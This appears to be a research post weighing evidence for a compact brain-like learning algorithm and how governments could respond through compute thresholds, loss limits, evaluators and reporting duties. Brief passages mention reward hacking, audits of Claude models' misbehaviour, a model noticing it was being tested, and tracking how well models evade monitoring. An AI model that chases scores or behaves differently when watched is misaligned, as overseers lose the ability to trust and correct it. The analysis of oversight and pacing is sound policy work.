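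The newborn comparison would barely help us choose between the accounts, because a generic network that matched a chick would have done so without either the proposed compact algorithm or evolved priors. The comparison's ratio is slightly above one because gradient descent is also a short algorithm, so the network's success would make a short recipe for the rest a little more plausible.

### Working out the odds

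Suppose somebody starts with odds of 1 to 4 on the compact-algorithm account, a probability of 20 per cent. The small laboratory's result would multiply those odds by 20. A bare cortical rule, which neuroscientists have confirmed throughout the cortex but nobody has shown to learn from little data, would multiply them by 2. Even that is generous, since it requires the chance of finding such a rule to be twice as high under the compact-algorithm account as under the evolved-priors account, such as 60 per cent against 30 per cent. All these numbers are illustrative.

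| What people have learned | Odds on a compact algorithm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| A bare cortical rule | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| A qualifying small-laboratory result | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| Both, multiplied as if they were unrelated | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The last row is wrong if the laboratory built its system by copying the rule. The correct calculation is

ratio for both = ratio for the laboratory's result × ratio for the rule, given that result.

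If the system works because it copies the rule, somebody must have found the rule, whichever account is true, so the second factor is 1 and the odds stay at 5 to 1. The final odds would be the same if the discovery of the rule were reported first. That news would double the odds, and the laboratory's later success would multiply them by only 10.

A factor of 2 would understate the evidence if the laboratory had ignored neuroscience altogether and neuroscientists later found the same procedure in the cortex. That finding would show that the brain uses the algorithm that had worked in the machine.

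Signals can also share a cause that has nothing to do with brains. Suppose scores jump in the same month on Atari, BabyLM and the Slowrun, and each jump has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the jumps were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 64, turning 1 to 4 into 16 to 1. But if one company had set thousands of AI agents to tuning neglected methods on all three tests, the jumps would count as one piece of evidence. A single ratio of 4 would only make the odds even, and they should move less than that once people know about the agents.

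### A year with no news

If a compact algorithm has a 30 per cent chance of producing a qualifying result within ten years, and the chance is the same each year, it is about 3.5 per cent a year. Under the costly-prior account it is about 0.15 per cent. A year without a result is therefore almost equally likely under both:

0.965 ÷ 0.9985 = 0.966.

A year in which laboratories announce no result supporting a compact algorithm lowers its probability from 20 per cent to 19.5. Ten such years would lower it to about 15 per cent. If laboratories would announce only half of such results, one year without an announcement would lower it only to 19.7 per cent.

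The lack of a breakthrough in earlier decades is even weaker evidence, because few people could have afforded the experiments. The commenter who priced 3 × 10²³ operations (roughly a human lifetime's worth, on some estimates) at $200,000 in 2025 expects that to fall to about $30,000 within five years, and thinks falling costs alone could justify a chance of up to about 25 per cent that human-level AI arrives within ten years. That is only about 3 per cent a year, so even someone who takes the possibility seriously should expect many years to pass without it.

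### Byrnes's timetable

Byrnes expects a long period in which existing AI can do everything the new method does, only better. The new method might win a few benchmarks and find some niche uses, but most people would ignore it. Eventually it would do something impressive, such as helping with AI research or opening up a large new market. From then on, he expects superintelligence to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. The *AI 2027* scenario puts the equivalent step for language models at millions of person-years.

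He estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take two years or less of calendar time. He doesn't rule out a single training run passing both points in the same week.

He argues that language models owe most of their ability to copying human text, which he thinks brings rapid gains that then run out. By his reasoning, a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did, and anything that could stop it short of superintelligence would probably also have stopped it from being useful. Once it reached human level, developers could make it bigger, run it faster and have many copies share what they learned.

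He also thinks training a system from random weights to adult level might take only a couple of weeks. Developers would have made the algorithm fast while it was still a toy, because nobody wants to wait a year for an experiment.

On this timetable, the strongest signal may arrive at the same time as superintelligence. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 24 months, and outsiders need six months to replicate the laboratory's result. In a quarter of cases, superintelligence would arrive before they finished. Across all cases, the average warning left after replication would be less than seven months. This estimate is optimistic, because a system that could match the large laboratories would already be some way past the point of seeming irrelevant.

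### Would weaker versions come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has long argued that before any technology works very well, somebody builds a worse version that is still useful. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If he's right, there would be years of warning signs across the whole economy.

If evolution could build the brain's learning system only through steps that were each useful, engineers who found some of the parts should also get something useful. This argument supports his view.

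Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues the other side from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet humans transformed the planet, which he takes as a sign that small changes to a brain can produce sudden gains. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting strongly for intelligence until recently, so the rise looks abrupt only against the whole history of life. Engineers, by contrast, are always trying to make AI useful, so they should see the intermediate stages.

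Christiano's side adds that, before a system reaches human level, developers could use size, speed and copying to make up for a weaker algorithm. Byrnes answers that something would then have to keep the new method below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, while still letting it do impressive things. He can't think of anything that would do this, and challenges his critics to name something.

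The critic who proposed twenty separate innovations does identify remaining work, namely the thinking and experimenting needed to find the missing ones. Byrnes can dismiss this work only if few innovations are left to find. That is what the compact-algorithm account claims, so his timetable follows from the account and doesn't support it.

Another possible signal is the width of the human range, the gap in ability between ordinary people and the best. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, has collected cases in which machines took a long time to cross it. In chess they took decades, but people spent that time finding the method. Once they had it, AlphaZero went from random moves to beating the strongest chess program of its day within hours. We can't be sure how much this tells us about running a company or doing science, because AlphaZero could play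 millions of games against itself and always knew who had won.

A commenter who used to work in a lab that builds detailed models of the cortex hopes such systems will learn badly before they learn well, so that their makers have time to worry. Byrnes agrees that they will, and says they have been learning badly for decades. So the two disagree less about whether weaker versions will exist than about whether anyone will notice them. Fixed-data tests are therefore more valuable than their ratio of 4 suggests, because they can reveal an improvement in a toy system with no commercial use.

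### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts also searched nearly forty technological trends for sudden jumps and found ten events that each produced more than a century of progress at the previous rate. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

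Large jumps do happen, but this sample probably makes them look more common than they are, because AI Impacts looked for trends in which people suspected one. If a quarter of trends had a large jump over a century, the chance of one in any given trend over 25 years, the longest wait in Byrnes's range, would be about 7 per cent.

That figure is hard to apply to AI because the size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends on how fast the earlier trend was. Byrnes predicts a thousandfold saving in compute. If algorithms already improve tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, that saving equals three years of progress. If they improve by 30 per cent a year, which Byrnes thinks plausible, it equals 26 years. Both are far short of a century, so the more relevant comparison is with the smaller jumps, which were several times as common.

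Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, with some hesitation, nuclear chain reactions. Physicists had to understand the nucleus before they could produce a chain reaction, and he thinks a missing piece of understanding could be delaying AI in the same way. Even then, there was more warning than his timetable allows. Six and a half years passed between the discovery of fission in December 1938 and the first bomb, largely because making the fissile material took an enormous industrial effort, and Byrnes expects his algorithm to need no such effort.

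### When AI does the searching

In 2025 Byrnes expected language models to help search for a new algorithm the way search engines and programming libraries already did. He didn't think they would become good enough to find it themselves.

In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as an example of how long a simple answer might stay hidden. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old conjecture. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that mathematicians at Anthropic worked with the company's Claude models and published about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problems among the long-standing questions that AI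 has helped resolve.

This damages one of Byrnes's arguments, because he can no longer assume that AI will remain a minor tool in research. But it strengthens another by making the sudden breakthrough he describes more likely to come soon, if there is an algorithm to find, even though that algorithm has stayed hidden for decades. The proof doesn't show that the answer was simple. It is seventeen million lines long, though formal proofs spell out every step, so a short idea could lie behind a very long proof.

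*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI research suits current AI systems even better than mathematics does. If so, success in mathematics could carry over to learning algorithms. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. An AI that keeps combining known ideas and testing the results could therefore achieve a lot without deep theory. As an example, Patel cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because its main ingredient was already known.

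Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Lowering the loss on 100 million tokens is a well-defined problem, and scoring an attempt takes little time or compute, so agents can try one change after another and keep whatever helps. Ord's caveat matters if Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm does nothing impressive until it is almost complete, because agents would then get little guidance from the score along the way and would have to know what to look for. The transformer combined parts that already worked, so it fits the twenty-innovations view better than Byrnes's.

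### Faster research and shorter warnings

There is already evidence that AI has sped up AI research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually deep access to the company's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the investigation took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

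The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. But other companies' figures also suggest an increase. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be going. Algorithms are only one source of progress, and training compute is the other. To double overall progress without faster growth in compute, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms also takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress goes as the square root of labour when compute for experiments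 is fixed:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments).

Tripling the speed therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find and estimates about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve times.

This applies to Byrnes's timetable. Fifteen people would need two years to do 30 person-years of research. If AI made them ten times as productive and labour were the only limit, they would finish in about ten weeks. If experiments mattered as much as labour, the work would go √10 times as fast and take between seven and eight months. Byrnes expects experiments with the new algorithm to need few resources, so ten weeks might be the closer estimate. But ten weeks leaves time for only five consecutive two-week training runs, and waiting for results could become the bottleneck he asked his critics to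 name.

Extra labour helps less if the brain's efficiency comes from costly priors. Suppose engineers need ten years to recreate them, nine of them spent waiting for a huge search to run. Ten times the labour would cut the remaining year to about five weeks but wouldn't shorten the search. To do that, AI would have to find a better search method. One that needed a tenth of the computation would cut the nine years to less than one, and a surge of new methods might well include it. So AI could shorten lead times under both accounts, but through different improvements.

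OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes that a surge of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as early as 2027, overfeed.news reports. He also expects further transformative abilities when loss on OpenAI's code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76 in about September 2026, the loss would reach that range in five to six months at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for recent months, or in 18 to 24 months at the slower average since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year.

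Which rate to use depends on whether the recent acceleration is real. If gw is right that two years of delayed work arrived at once, the steep part of the curve doesn't show a lasting speedup, and the longer wait is the better guess. The window is also a guess. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Faster research would also change who sees the signals first. If AI agents find the algorithm, it will probably happen inside a large company, which has the most agents and chips. A small laboratory may never produce the result that outsiders are waiting for. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of the assessment, to avoid helping competitors, and a company might withhold a new learning algorithm for the same reason.

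Outsiders can be months behind even when a company cooperates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, 16 weeks later. Well-informed forecasters also underestimated the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

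Abundant AI labour would also weaken some of the signals. A jump on fixed-data tests has a likelihood ratio of 4 partly because such jumps are rare when people improve ordinary networks by hand. If AI agents could work through years of neglected ideas in a month, jumps would become common whichever hypothesis is true. If the chances of a jump under the two hypotheses rose from 40 and 10 per cent to 60 and 40 per cent, the ratio would fall to 1.5. A jump would still have the most useful lead time of the signals, but it would prove little more than the newborn comparison.

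## What governments and laboratories could do with an early signal

If outsiders had less than seven months of warning, on average, after replicating a small laboratory's breakthrough, governments would have to rely mostly on rules and agreements already in place. The rules now in force would probably not apply to such a laboratory.

### How present rules choose their targets

Most laws on advanced AI define which models they cover by training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess the model's dangers and report serious incidents. The Commission uses 10²³ operations as a rough guide for the lighter duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

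California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Caputo points out that frontier AI laws largely assume that more pretraining is the way to more advanced AI.

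Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations has already weakened that assumption. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, although co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would impose costs on smaller developers, and says leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times as many (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The gap is smaller for most of Anthropic's models, but the worry about costs will grow as chips get cheaper. At $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ operations, reaching 10²⁵ costs about $7 million. If the price falls to $30,000 within five years, it will cost $1 million.

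Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its July version matched duties to the size of the developer and concentrated on the largest companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

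Outside evaluation and pre-release approval are poorly suited to a small developer that uses its system only internally. Evaluators can enter a company only after somebody has identified it, and an approval requirement doesn't restrain a developer that never releases its system.

The United States also controls exports of advanced chips. In 2023 it extended those controls to the RTX 4090, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. Export controls can slow a country that wants 100,000 chips, but they do little to stop a person from getting one and have no effect on chips people already own.

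### One gaming card for a year

If Byrnes is right that one gaming card could train a human-level system, that system would fall far below every compute threshold, because the card performs at most 3.15 × 10²¹ operations in a year.

| Threshold | Operations | One gaming card for a year | Ten H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guide for general-purpose models | 10²³ | 32 times below | 3 times above |
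| Cap in one proposed treaty | 10²⁴ | 320 times below | 3 times below |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3,200 times below | 32 times below |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 32,000 times below | 320 times below |

The card would take about 3,200 years to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Even Knoche's minimum for training a human-level system, 3 × 10²⁴ operations, is less than a third of that threshold. Knoche expects the true figure to be higher, but the thresholds could miss such a system even if Byrnes is wrong about the single card.

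Lawmakers can't fix this by lowering the compute threshold. A threshold of 6 × 10²⁰ operations, Byrnes's lower figure for a human childhood, would cover anyone who ran a gaming graphics card for ten weeks, and the Slowrun's largest entry. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if its abilities justify it, but the Commission would first have to learn that the model existed.

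### Limits based on pretraining loss

When OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026, Pachocki also proposed using loss to set limits on development (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss, and other measurements. They would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. One milestone might be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

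Loss has some advantages for this purpose. It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, it saturates more slowly than most benchmarks, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

Comparing losses between companies is harder. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a simple per-token limit sooner. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy. For example, dividing the total loss by the number of characters would give both models the same score.

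Kaplan replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. Because loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a limit could stop the wrong model. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, and scored 149. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

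Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or train partly for something other than predicting the next token. Making a finished model do worse on capability tests would mean selling a worse product or lying about it.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and a mistake in one reward can teach a model to chase scores. Among four recent Claude models, those built on stronger pretraining misbehaved less in automated audits, where scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is weak because the largest model was also the most likely to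 notice that it was being tested. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds Anthropic's point that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

The figures in 机器之心's report also show that progress has accelerated at more than one company. Anthropic's loss fell about twice as fast between April and November 2026 as over the previous three years, a much smaller speedup than OpenAI's sevenfold one.

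Under Anthropic's alternative, companies would keep loss as an early warning and also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait some days before using it for capabilities research.

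Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would welcome a loss limit despite its faults. In their extreme example of gaming the measure, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. Progress could catch up very quickly if someone stole those algorithms or a company abandoned the limit.

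In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose restricting the research as well. Companies would log what every chip was doing and move computing power away from capabilities research. In one example, capabilities research's share of computing power falls from 66 to 20 per cent.

### Would a small developer show up?

A loss limit would probably not detect a small developer with a brain-like algorithm. The developer wouldn't be a party to the agreement, and the system might not assign probabilities to tokens. If it did assign them, its loss on OpenAI's code would be high until it learned to program, and perhaps afterwards, since even a skilled programmer would probably do badly at guessing every token of an unfamiliar program.

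The capability tests in Anthropic's proposal could detect such a system if evaluators had access to the place where it was being developed and ran the tests there. But on Byrnes's timetable, the system would score poorly until shortly before it became dangerous.

A large company becomes more likely to make the discovery as AI agents take over the search. An evaluator with an employee's access could then notice a small experimental network learning unusually fast, even if nobody planned to release it. The evaluator's job would have to include small experiments as well as the company's strongest models.

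### Whether controlling compute would still help

Byrnes thinks compute governance would help only marginally, because tens of thousands of actors could train the system he expects. A reader of his 2025 essay concluded that governance would then be close to hopeless, and that researchers would have to make such AI safe before anyone invented it.

Controls on chips couldn't prevent the discovery of a compact learning algorithm, but they could limit what happened next. A person with one graphics card could run one system, or perhaps a few. Running a million copies would still take a data centre, and a government could require data-centre owners to identify large customers. These controls would give governments more time only if a few copies couldn't do serious harm or secretly obtain more computing power.

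Knoche, by contrast, expects developers to gain sample efficiency mostly by using more compute. If so, a government that controls large clusters also controls who can build efficient learners. The Slowrun supports Knoche's expectation for ordinary networks, though not necessarily for a brain-like algorithm.

Ordinary progress may weaken compute controls anyway. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, sees Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. One such plan would let companies publish better algorithms, assuming that inspectors watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's disclosure referred to most of its models, not all, so the strongest could have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. If the dangerous abilities appear only in those models, monitoring would still work for a while.

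In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested how much developers could improve their models without more compute. They trained small language models at two sizes, with and without particular inventions. Some inventions, such as a better way of marking word positions, helped at both sizes, and together these cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Others made the small models worse and matched the baseline only as size increased. They conclude that hardware restrictions would slow progress but not stop it.

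A factor of 3.5 is small compared with the gap in the table. A developer would need more than six independent savings of that size to train a 10²⁵-operation model on one gaming card. The experiment supports the view that compute controls weaken gradually. A compact algorithm would instead defeat them by closing the whole gap at once.

How quickly a compute cap weakens also affects whether governments should restrict research on algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a proposed treaty that would cap training at 10²⁴ operations. The treaty's drafters assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, and partly for this reason they would also ban some research. At that rate, after five years developers could do under the cap what once took 243 times as much compute.

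But if most improvements depend on scale, they will shrink if compute stops growing. Forethought calculates that, for training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, compared with every 7 months when compute was allowed to grow. At the slower rate, five years would weaken a cap on compute by a factor of about 25. Most of the measured gain at fixed compute came from the transformer, so the rate could be even lower without another invention of that size. If improvements do depend on scale, a firm cap would make restrictions on research less necessary.

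Restrictions on research become less effective if developers keep scaling up. Forethought, for example, imagines a world that never discovered the transformer. With today's compute, even a badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as the older networks, so researchers would almost certainly notice it. Both arguments concern algorithms that need scale. Byrnes expects an algorithm that would work on a single graphics card, so a cap on compute wouldn't stop it, and researchers might find it without growing budgets.

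### Actions that don't need a signal

A government can compare the cost of a false alarm with the benefit of acting when the danger is real. An action is worth taking if

odds that the algorithm is compact > cost of a false alarm ÷ benefit if the algorithm is compact.

At the illustrative starting odds of 1 to 4, an action is worth taking if its harm in a false alarm would be less than a quarter of its benefit in a real one. A confirmed jump on fixed-data tests would make the odds even, so the harm could be as large as the benefit. A qualifying result from a small laboratory would bring the odds to 5 to 1, and the harm could then be five times the benefit. This rule doesn't account for timing, because a compact algorithm might exist but take twenty years to find. That possibility is a good reason to do research now but a poor reason to impose emergency controls.

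| Action | Signal needed | Time to put in place | Cost of a false alarm | Risk of speeding up imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research on brain-like systems | None | Months to start, years for results | Researchers' time | Low if it avoids the learning algorithm itself |
| Independent fixed-data tests | None | About six months | Small | Moderate if the evaluator publishes winning methods |
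| Confidential replication | A jump on fixed-data tests | Weeks if an evaluator is ready | A short delay for the developer | Low unless details leak |
| Restricting publication | A replicated small-laboratory result | Days by agreement, a year or more by law | Slower science and less outside checking | Lower for the method, but secrecy may itself attract attention |
| Reporting duties for small developers | The same | A year or more, or weeks under a power granted in advance | Paperwork for thousands of harmless projects | High, because the rule announces the discovery |
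| Limits on scaling up the method | The same | Weeks for large companies | Delayed research and products | Moderate |

These times and costs are rough judgements.

Safety research passes the test easily. A brain-like system would get its motives partly from built-in rewards, so researchers need to know which rewards would make it care about people. Ten researchers paid $300,000 a year each would cost $15 million over five years, a small fraction of what Flapping Airplanes has raised. They can study those rewards without trying to discover how the cortex learns, so their work would be of limited help to anyone building such a system.

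An independent evaluator could run fixed-data tests with secret tasks, retrain each entry from random weights and record the compute used. A training run of 2 × 10²² operations, Byrnes's prediction for a human-level system, would cost about $13,000 at the price above. The evaluator should also cap compute on some tests. If AI agents make jumps common, only results under the cap should trigger further action.

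### Actions that need a strong signal

Publishing a result could create competitors even if the laboratory kept its method secret, because people search harder for something they know exists. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 groups are looking for the algorithm, each with a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding it in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 3 per cent. If news of a success raises the number of groups to 1,000 and triples each one's chance, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 63 per cent.

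Evaluators have a reason to check a promising result confidentially. The developer could share the code with two or three evaluators who agree not to publish it, and announce nothing until they finish checking. This protects against error less well than open replication, but better than keeping the result inside the laboratory.

If the result holds up, the laboratory and the evaluators could agree within days to withhold the method. A legal ban would take much longer and would face free speech objections. Withholding would also keep the method from safety researchers, so the agreement should give some of them access. If the result turned out to be wrong, a ban of a few months would do limited harm, but an open-ended one could suppress useful work on efficient learning for years.

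Extending reporting duties to small developers would be slower and more expensive. If 20,000 developers each spent 50 hours on compliance at $100 an hour, the total cost would be $100 million. A better rule would require a report only when a system that started from random weights reached a listed ability using, say, a hundredth of the usual compute. Few harmless projects would meet that condition. The rule would depend on honest reporting, since inspectors couldn't monitor every gaming graphics card.

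Large companies are easier to restrain, and they could scale up a new algorithm fastest. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require companies to slow frontier development with little setup time. After a result is replicated, the government could take a narrower step and temporarily limit how much compute any company gives the new method. This could leave the companies' other research alone, so a false alarm would do less harm.

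New legislation would probably come too late for any of this. SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect, and Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Legislators could instead grant the powers in advance, specify what evidence would activate them, and set an expiry date. Regulators could then act within weeks of a confirmed result, and companies would know beforehand what a false alarm might cost them.
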